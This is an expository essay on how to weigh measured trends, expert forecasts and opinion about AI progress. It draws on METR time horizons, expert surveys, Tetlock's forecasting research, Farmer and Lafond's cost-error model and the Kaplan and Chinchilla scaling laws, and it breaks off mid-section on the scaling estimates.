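# Trend data, forecasts and opinion as evidence about AI progress

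## What counts as trend data, as a forecast and as an opinion?

The three main kinds of evidence about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading are trend data, forecasts and opinion. Trend data are measurements, such as the test scores and task lengths that researchers record as new AI systems come out. Forecasts come from experts and practised forecasters, in surveys and on prediction platforms. Opinion appears in essays, interviews and posts. Governments, companies and investors rely on all three when they plan, though the three often seem to conflict.

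Three sources from 2026 illustrate the difficulty. In January METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a table of "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. Since 2024 the figure had doubled about every 89 days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a survey from that spring on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that outdoes strong professionals in all non-physical work). The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an essay in News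 India Times, said of intelligence that "its power is unlikely to keep climbing".

How much should each of these change what a reader believes? Should the table outweigh the other two because it consists of measurements?

A measured trend is a series of measurements of the same quantity at different dates or scales. METR's table is one. Another would be the scores of successive systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. What a table of this sort reports directly is past performance on particular tasks. METR's January figures rest on 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and on the page where it keeps the series current, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation describes them as self-contained, well specified and open to automatic scoring. Strictly read, then, the 320 minutes concern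 Opus 4.5, those tasks and the tools that METR gave the model. (In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so its current values differ somewhat from January's.)

A forecast is a statement about the future specific enough to score, usually with a date and a number or probability. A date for AGI barely qualifies, since people disagree about what AGI is. The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this by asking when more than half of its own panelists would agree that AGI exists, under a numerical definition. The system must be on the market, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A forecast is still a judgement, however well informed. The median expert forecast was 2050,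 with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and these numbers record what the experts thought in April and May 2026.

An opinion piece is an essay, interview or post whose author says where AI is heading, usually without a date or probability that anyone could score. In a typical piece in News India Times, the author argues that intelligence achieves most where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting, and that people therefore apply it there first. The remaining problems, in the author's view, such as curing cancer, need experiments on living systems that take years to respond. This argument is as good as its premises, whoever makes it. But the author's prediction, "unlikely to keep climbing", has no date, so nobody will be able to mark it right or wrong.

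Many documents mix trend data, forecasts and opinion, and an essay can contain excellent data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) quotes METR's measurements, restates a numerical forecast and comments on both within a few paragraphs. Each statement therefore has to be classified separately.

### The assumption of continuity

A table by itself contains nothing about the future. To get something out of it about next year, someone has to extrapolate, that is, continue a fitted curve beyond the range of the data. It helps to write the reasoning out for a quantity on which the table and the survey both bear, the date at which an AI system first completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success:

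1. On April 20, 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours.
2. Over the whole series since 2019, time horizons have doubled about every 196 days.
3. They will go on doubling at that rate.
4. Therefore the 80% time horizon will reach eight hours around August 2027.

Eight hours is 2.4 doublings above 1.5 hours. (METR fitted the 196-day doubling time to horizons at 50% success, but it finds a very similar trend at 80%.) The first two steps report measurements. The third assumes continuity, meaning that whatever process produced the trend will keep producing it, and a longer or cleaner table of measurements could not establish that.

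Philosophers call this general difficulty the problem of induction, which David Hume set out in the eighteenth century. A regularity that has held in every case so far need not hold in the next one. Anyone who replies that regularities have mostly lasted in the past is already assuming that the past is a guide to the future.

Hume's problem applies to every view of the future, including the sceptic's, so it is not an argument against extrapolation in particular. It does show that the dispute is about step 3. There can be good reasons to accept that step, such as knowledge of what drives the trend or how similar trends have fared, and good reasons to doubt it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report whose prose was mostly drafted by language models under human direction and checking, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about largely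 assuming that the current course of investment, scaling and improvement will persist. They also list what could end it: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. Most of these would show up in trend data only after they had happened.

Step 2 also requires someone to choose which stretch of the past the future will resemble. From the same measurements, METR's table gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Models would reach eight hours in about March 2027 at the 131-day rate, and before the end of 2026 at the 89-day rate.

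On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave even odds of reaching this same milestone by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on other forecasting questions) named 2028. Both dates are later than the slowest of the three extrapolations. A vague definition can't explain the gap, because the extrapolations and the panel's forecasts are about the same number on the same chart. The panelists generally expected the doubling to slow down. Early evidence went against this when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours at the end of the year. One model doesn't settle a question about 2030, but more measurements of this kind can.

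Extrapolation and judgement also overlap in practice. Cotra based her January 2026 forecast on Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and a long-run trend of horizons doubling a little less than twice a year. That implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She then raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster than the long-run one. By March, METR had put the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". Most of her 24 hours came from the data and the rest from judgement, though choosing to start from the long-run rate also took judgement. When people contrast data with opinion, they are therefore comparing an extrapolation, which adds an assumption to the data, with a judgement that may well draw on the same data.

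### Evidential weight

To ask how much each should count, one needs a measure of counting. The standard one is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It enters the calculation through Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose the claim is that AI systems will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success before the end of 2027, and that a reader starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. A new model's result then falls on the existing trend line. The reader thinks this result had a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability rises from 50% to 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The 60% and 20% are invented, and in real cases most of the work is estimating them.

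A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so it should not change anyone's belief. The heads of AI companies predict that AGI is near, but they would probably say the same if it were far off, which brings the ratio closer to 1. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers organisation's review of expert forecasts, points out that they believe in AI more than most people, which is partly why they hold the job, and that they have funds to raise. The review also says that they have the best view of unreleased systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Their statements therefore deserve some weight, though less than their confidence suggests.

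The ratios of several sources multiply only if the sources are independent, and these are not. Forecasters use the trend data. Cotra began from METR's trend, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict METR's own number. Essayists choose which data to cite. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania admits that people who regard AI as a normal technology, himself included, prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. He then reproduces a chart from another essayist, Ramez Naam, and a reader who is impressed by the chart in both places has counted it twice. People on all sides also read the METR chart selectively. In The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reporter describes researchers and investors searching it for signs of a slowdown, of acceleration, or of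 what they already believed.

Treating overlapping sources as independent can produce a large error. Three independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would move even odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the second and third only repeat the first, the probability should be 75%. Real sources fall somewhere between these two cases, and partial overlap requires a separate formula.

### Test scores, usefulness at work and effects on society

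A likelihood ratio depends on both the evidence and the claim, so the same measurement can be strong evidence about one claim and hardly any evidence about another. This matters here because "AI progress" can mean three different claims: that AI systems will score higher on tests, that they will be more useful at work, or that they will change society.

METR's table measures benchmark performance, whose real-world meaning "remains unclear" according to the abstract of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR also says that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its human timings reflect a newcomer who lacks background knowledge of the project, and an experienced employee would be quicker. Its tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no program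 can check. Similarly, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls that by 2018 language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most purposes.

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

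There are now some direct figures on how useful AI is at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often its coding agents finish real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a human two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these data with the test-based charts. He calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are unreliable, because he gets his benchmark figures by converting scores on a composite index into METR's units, but the conversion alone would be hard to accept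 as the explanation for such a large gap. OpenAI's figures are also a measured trend, in which success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Naam's dispute with the METR chart therefore involves two sets of measurements, which measure different quantities.

Effects on society come later still. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists from its deployment in common products, and both from the onset of measurable change in productivity, labour markets or security. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed adoption by two to four decades. AI may spread faster, as ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Much of the published pessimism is about these later effects. The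 headline verdict in *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), an article on Stanford's long-running study of AI, is that AI "is not yet paying its way", which concerns money rather than capability, although the study's finding that scaling is hitting limits does bear on capability. The essayist in News India Times accepts that AI has changed coding and mathematics, but argues that there are bottlenecks like those in the Manhattan Project, where the Los Alamos laboratory took 4% of the budget and the plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80%. Whether that argument is right has little bearing on the probability of a further doubling on METR's chart.

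The opening disagreement is therefore smaller than it looked, but it remains. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast is for eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and AGI in 2050. These dates need not conflict, because no row of METR's table measures AGI. To challenge the 2050 date, an extrapolator has to assume both that the trend will continue and that success on tidy software tasks carries over to the work of lawyers, managers and nurses' supervisors. Evidence for the second assumption has to come from those workplaces.

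## How well has extrapolating a trend worked for other technologies?

The August 2027 date for eight-hour tasks depended on time horizons continuing to double at their old rate. Nobody can check in advance whether they will, but researchers have tested how well simple extrapolation would have predicted other things whose outcomes are now known. Some compared it with experts' predictions on the same questions. Others used old price records to measure how far off a continued trend would have been.

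### Extrapolation against experts

The largest comparison covered politics and economics. Over almost twenty years, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, from 1.75% to 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration (whether the things an expert called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time) and discrimination (whether the expert gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't).

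Tetlock also worked out how several mechanical methods would have scored. The crudest gave each outcome a third of the points, which he compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Simple extrapolation rules assumed that the recent past would continue, so on the growth question they would favour the band where growth had recently been. The most elaborate method used statistical models that predict a quantity from its own recent values and from those of related quantities.

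Gardner and Tetlock, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), write that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing but slightly worse than extrapolation rules, which predicted more of the same. The statistical models did far better than both the rules and the average expert. In a passage from his book quoted in the blog post *book review expert political judgment* (2019), Tetlock writes that the best human forecasters struggled to predict more than 20% of the variability in outcomes, while the models explained 47% on average.

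Only the statistical models, which did more than continue a line, beat the experts by a wide margin. Simple extrapolation, which is what most people do when they read a trend chart, did slightly better than the average expert and no better than some. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many sources and tended to speak in probabilities, sometimes did slightly better than the extrapolation rules. Those he called hedgehogs, who fitted everything to one big idea, did worse than random guessing.

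The test was also hard on the experts. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock left out questions experts would have thought too easy, so the results don't cover matters on which a field agrees. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) concede that the study gave the experts little reason to try hard, since they were anonymous and there were no public winners or losers. Collins suspects that many experts answered without much thought. These problems weaken the study as a measure of experts' best forecasting. They matter less for judging how far to trust an expert's passing remark about the future, which is what many predictions about AI are.

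Experts also do worse the further ahead they forecast. In a class on forecasting that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that on questions five years ahead hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance, and that those who do still fail to beat simple extrapolation. There may be exceptions. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored answers to some questions that Tetlock had put to forecasters in 1988 and 1997, with deadlines up to 25 years away. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to national borders. The samples were small, and the researchers offer the result mainly as a reason to run better studies.

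Predicting "more of the same" is a bolder claim about technology than about politics, so it needs its own evidence. In politics it usually means that nothing changes, for example that the government stays in office or a border stays where it is. For a technology it means that costs keep falling at the same rate as before.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts of energy technology costs with forecasts from two formulas, Moore's law and Wright's law. The experts' forecasts came from elicitations, structured surveys in which specialists give a range of probable future costs. Moore's law is best known as the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, but forecasters now use a general form in which a technology's cost falls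 by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aeroplanes, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles.

For six technologies, Meng and colleagues used formulas to make forecasts from various past years, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the formulas' central estimates were closer. In a second exercise, on the costs of ten technologies in 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the formulas'. Together, these results suggest that the experts were overconfident, as Tetlock also found.

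Yet all the methods, including the formulas that extrapolate trends, underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policy, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six technologies are far from six independent trials, because the same cause could have affected them all. The comparison is therefore good evidence that formulas can beat specialists, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

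Experts can also be too optimistic. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. They list herding and vested interests among the possible sources of bias in expert opinion. They still recommend using expert judgement alongside extrapolation rather than replacing it.

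### Progress with time and progress with production

Moore's law predicts falling costs from the passage of time, while Wright's law predicts them from experience of making the product. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both on 51 products and technologies and found that they forecast about equally well.

This is mostly because cumulative production of many products grows at a fairly steady exponential rate, and when it does, the two laws make the same prediction. Suppose cost falls by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Then cost falls by 20% every two years, or about 11% a year. A chart of log cost against time will be just as straight as one against log cumulative production, so nobody could tell from the fit whether time or production is closer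 to the cause.

Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production in the same example slows to doubling every four years, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by only about 5% a year, while extending the time trend still gives 11%. Lafond and colleagues therefore consider the time trend more convenient for business-as-usual forecasts, and Wright's law more useful for policy questions, such as what a subsidy would achieve.

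That holds only if production drives costs. Cheaper goods sell more, so some of the causation may run from cost to production. Other researchers have found fields in which costs fell exponentially although experience, as they measured it, did not grow exponentially. Lafond and colleagues also gave Wright's law some advantage in their tests by supplying the true figures for future production, which a forecaster working at the time would have had to predict.

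For AI, the closest equivalent of production is probably the money and computing power that companies put into new systems. Both have grown quickly throughout the period METR's table covers. Anyone who extends a chart of AI performance against release date is therefore also predicting that this growth will continue, even if the chart doesn't show spending.

### The expected size of the error

Extrapolation can be more accurate than experts and still be inaccurate, so anyone planning around a forecast needs to know how far off it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond derived an estimate of this error and tested it on price and cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer.

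Their model is a random walk with drift. It uses the logarithm of cost, so that equal percentage changes count as equal steps:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the technology's underlying yearly change. The shock is the effect of whatever else happened that year, such as a shortage or an unusually good redesign. The shock's typical size, K, measures how erratic the technology is. With a drift of −0.50 and no shock, cost falls by 39% in a year.

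This model is a random walk, so the effects of shocks last. If a shortage leaves the cost 20% higher than expected, next year's change starts from that higher level, and the cost doesn't tend to return to a fixed trend line. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts from this model were more accurate on average than forecasts from a fitted line, especially over short periods.

A forecaster simply takes the latest cost and applies the average past yearly change for each year ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways.

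One source of forecast error is the new shocks that arrive each year. Each shock has a variance (average squared size) of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so t years of shocks contribute t × K². Because good and bad years partly cancel, the typical error from this source grows with the square root of t, doubling only when the forecast reaches four times as far ahead.

The other error is that the forecaster has the slope slightly wrong. To estimate the drift, the forecaster averages m past yearly changes. Each contains a shock, and the average of m shocks has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats this error every year in the same direction, so it never cancels. After t years it is t times as large, and its variance is t² × K²/m.

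Adding the two variances gives K² × (t + t²/m). A last correction is necessary because K is itself an estimate from the same m changes. If the past happened to be quiet, the estimate is too low, and later errors will look large beside it. With this correction the formula is:

mean squared error, in units of K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The shocks and the misestimated slope contribute equally when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back (t = m). At shorter distances the shocks contribute more, and a longer record would not reduce them.

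For transistors, Farmer and Lafond have 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Over five years the drift adds up to −2.5, so the forecast is a 12-fold fall in cost. The formula gives 36/34 × (5 + 25/37), or about 6.0. Multiplying its square root, 2.45, by K gives 0.59. This is the typical error in the logarithm of cost, so the typical error in cost is a factor of e^0.59, or 1.8. A forecaster who predicted a 12-fold fall should not have been surprised by a fall of anywhere from 7-fold to 22-fold.

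The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster, with a drift of −0.84, but much more erratically, with a K of 0.83, and the record has only 12 yearly changes. The five-year forecast is a 67-fold fall. The formula now gives 11/9 × (5 + 25/12), or about 8.7, and the typical error is a factor of 11.5, so the range runs from a 6-fold fall to a 770-fold fall. Only the first forecast is precise enough to be much use for setting a budget, although both use the same method and both trends would look impressive on a logarithmic chart.

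Across the 53 technologies, those that improved fastest were generally also the least predictable in absolute terms, with the noise K roughly three-quarters of the drift. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this, but they suggest that investors in technology may be trading risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

### The test on past data

Farmer and Lafond used hindcasts to test whether real errors match the formula. A hindcast is a forecast made using only data up to a past date, then scored against what followed. For each technology, they started from every possible year in the record, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

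The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, in the way the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what the plain formula gave. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Farmer and Lafond traced the excess error to shocks that are not independent from year to year. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, and the same is true of slow years, so the shocks cancel out less than the plain formula assumes. They therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. A carry-over of 0.63 brought the predicted errors into line with the real ones.

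Some of that agreement comes from picking 0.63 to make the errors match. Still, one number had to work for twenty forecast distances at once, and it might easily have failed. However, when they estimated the carry-over directly from the price records, they got about 0.25, which is too small to explain the errors. Many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years, too few to show whether the true carry-over is larger or the model is leaving something out.

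With a carry-over of 0.63, the five-year figures for the two examples become:

| | Transistors | DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per year | −0.50 | −0.84 |
| Yearly noise, K | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Past yearly changes, m | 37 | 12 |
| Predicted fall in cost over five years | 12-fold | 67-fold |
| Typical error if shocks are independent | factor of 1.8 | factor of 11.5 |
| Typical error if shocks carry over | factor of 2.2 | factor of about 24 |

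The last figure for sequencing is rough because the corrected formula is only approximate for short records. Given these larger errors, the chance that transistors would not get cheaper over five years is about one in a thousand, and the chance for sequencing is a little under one in ten. It was therefore fairly safe to predict that each technology would get cheaper, but much less safe to predict by how much.

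Farmer and Lafond also applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. In 2013 a panel cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. Continuing the trend to 2030 gives about 15 cents, but the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the actual price 19 times out of 20, runs from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. Even with 33 yearly changes to work with, they put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

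Over long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish this bias from chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Longer forecasts gave some evidence of bias, but they covered far fewer technologies. In the energy contest, by contrast, progress was faster than the formulas predicted. Neither study supports a general rule of adjusting extrapolated forecasts up or down.

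Farmer and Lafond tested how much history a forecaster should use by trying windows of between 4 and 16 yearly changes in technology costs. The errors fell as the windows got longer, roughly as they would if the underlying rate of progress were constant. (Too few of the records were long enough for a good test beyond 16.) If the rate had kept changing, old data would have been misleading and a short recent window would have done best. In the cost data, forecasters who gave most weight to recent years would on average have been reacting to noise. METR's doubling time for AI is 196 days over the whole series and 89 days since 2024. Anyone who prefers the 89-day figure therefore needs a reason beyond its being recent, such as a known change in how companies train their systems.

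Farmer and Lafond mention studies in which the rate of improvement in computers increased over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. The record for AI is short, and a series that began in 2019 has about seven yearly changes. For a two-year forecast, the plain formula then gives a mean squared error of 3.9 K², almost double the 2 K² that would remain if the forecaster knew the drift and the noise exactly.

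### Dropped technologies, breaks and units

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity (which had become more expensive). This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it should. They judged improvement on each complete record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster partway through a record could not have known whether a technology that was then getting cheaper would end up among the 53 or the 13. Farmer and Lafond checked that the results hold when they remove a random half of the 53, but that doesn't test the effect of leaving out the 13.

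Several of the technologies in the study had structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the process behind a trend. The model makes no special allowance for breaks, but the hindcasts include any errors they caused. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks were neither large enough nor common enough to destroy predictability. This finding is an average over many technologies, so it doesn't rule out large forecast errors for a single technology that has a break.

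In the United States, the cost of building coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Even if construction became cheap again, the total cost of coal electricity could not fall very far, because fuel makes up about 40% of it and the price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years. Better engineering could not have sustained the decline either. A typical plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, and raising that to two-thirds would only halve the fuel needed. Solar panels achieve a gain of that size in about seven and a half years. Someone extrapolating from total cost alone would have missed this limit, which was foreseeable from the components of the cost.

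The quantity being extrapolated also matters. Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential path. Yet they also calculated that if solar energy kept growing at the same rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They compared this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity by 2050. With 2027 now close, solar power supplies far less than a fifth of the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond had presented the calculation as a simple one without good error estimates. Unlike the cost of a panel, a share of a market has an upper limit, so its growth must slow at some point.

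The first of two further reasons for caution in applying these results to AI is its speed of improvement. Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than about 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Most of the others were industrial chemicals, which improved by a few per cent a year. Sequencing, the fastest, became cheaper by a factor of about 2.3 a year, whereas METR's time horizons have grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year even at the slower rate, a doubling every 196 days. The cost records contain nothing that fast, so a forecaster has to measure the noise in AI trends directly instead of estimating it from the other technologies.

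The second difference is the unit of measurement. A kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1980 is the same as a kilowatt-hour today, apart from differences in how clean or reliable the supply is. Farmer and Lafond also studied products with less consistent units, such as television sets, which improved so much that the price of "a television" hardly refers to one product over time. They think steadier units would have improved their forecasts. Most measures of AI ability have the same problem as the television set, or a worse one. A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, and a time horizon depends on which tasks its designers included and how long people took to complete them. When the trend in such a measure changes, the cause may be a change in AI progress or a flaw in the measure, and a forecaster can't tell which from the random-walk formula.

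## What do tables of scaling results allow one to predict?

A language model's loss is a steadier unit than a benchmark score or a time horizon. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−1.94, or about one in seven. Loss means the same thing for small and large models as long as the text and the way of cutting it into tokens stay the same.

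To find out how loss depends on size, researchers train many small models with different numbers of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets) and different amounts of training text. They record each model's final loss in a scaling table, with one row per training run. They then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the table and use it to predict the loss of a larger model that nobody has trained yet. Unlike the cost records of solar panels or transistors, a scaling table contains no dates, so predicting a date from it requires an assumption about when somebody will pay for the larger run.

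The best-known table comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because what people write next is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

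For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the calculation goes as follows:

- size term: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Only about 0.25 of the 1.94 loss can be reduced. Doubling the number of parameters would lower the loss by 0.018, and doubling the data would lower it by 0.029.

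The same formula gives 1.99 for Gopher, a model DeepMind had already built, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. This is worse, although Gopher is four times as large. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (its "compute"), so the two models need about the same compute.

### How a good fit gave bad advice

Gopher was typical of its time. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a later model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens or fewer. Developers were spending their growing budgets mainly on size, in line with the allocation in a scaling table available to them.

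That table came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along straight lines on logarithmic charts, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. From these lines they worked out that the best model size for a given amount of compute grew as the 0.73 power of compute, and the best amount of data as the 0.27 power. By this rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model 100^0.73, or about 29, times larger and train it on only about 3.5 times as much text.

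Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should each grow with compute raised to a power of about 0.5. With 100 times the compute, each should become about 10 times larger. The model sizes predicted by the two rules differ by a factor of nearly three when compute grows 100-fold, and by a factor of about eight when it grows 10,000-fold.

To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and it did better on most other benchmarks too. This was an out-of-sample test, because Chinchilla used far more compute than any run in the table. The comparison was not perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure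 that adjusts the parameters during training) and stored its parameters more precisely, and a trial with a much smaller model showed that these changes helped by themselves. A second comparison, at a smaller scale, avoided this problem. For 10^21 operations, Kaplan's rule gave a model size of about 4.7 billion parameters and the new rule about 2.8 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained both models with the same settings, and the smaller one did better.

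Kaplan's curves had fitted their data very well despite the error. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the parameters progressively smaller over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models. Any loss they measured partway through came before the small final adjustments, so short training looked worse than it would have with a schedule of matching length.

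In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found that much of the difference between the two laws comes from how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. The omission hardly matters in a large model. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion other parameters, and the embeddings would add about 5%. But one of Kaplan's small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, has 6.4 million embedding parameters and only 0.4 million others. As models grow from that size, the part that Kaplan counted grows much faster than the whole, which makes the exponent too large.

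To check this, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate results for 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, counted the parameters as Kaplan had, and fitted a new curve. Its exponent was close to Kaplan's 0.73, so the two tables were roughly consistent with a single underlying relation. Kaplan's exponent described small models with parameters counted in a particular way, and was inaccurate when developers applied it to models a hundred times larger.

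Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained real models instead. They reproduced one of Kaplan's curves by copying the batch size and learning-rate schedule and leaving the last layer out of the parameter count. That curve has an exponent of 0.88, while the figure of 0.73 applies after Kaplan's correction for batch size. The schedule began with a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the adjustments to the model gradually grow to full size. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 70 million parameters would finish training before the warm-up ended. A setting that is harmless in a large run can therefore distort the small runs, which determine the fitted curve.

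This failure differs from the structural breaks in the cost records, because nothing about language models had changed between the small runs and the large ones. The relation was slightly curved, but it looked straight over the range Kaplan and colleagues could test. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw some curvature in their own results, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large budgets.

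### Errors in the corrected table

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways. Two of them read the best model size fairly directly off the training results and gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. The third used the five-constant formula above and gave 0.46, with an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455.

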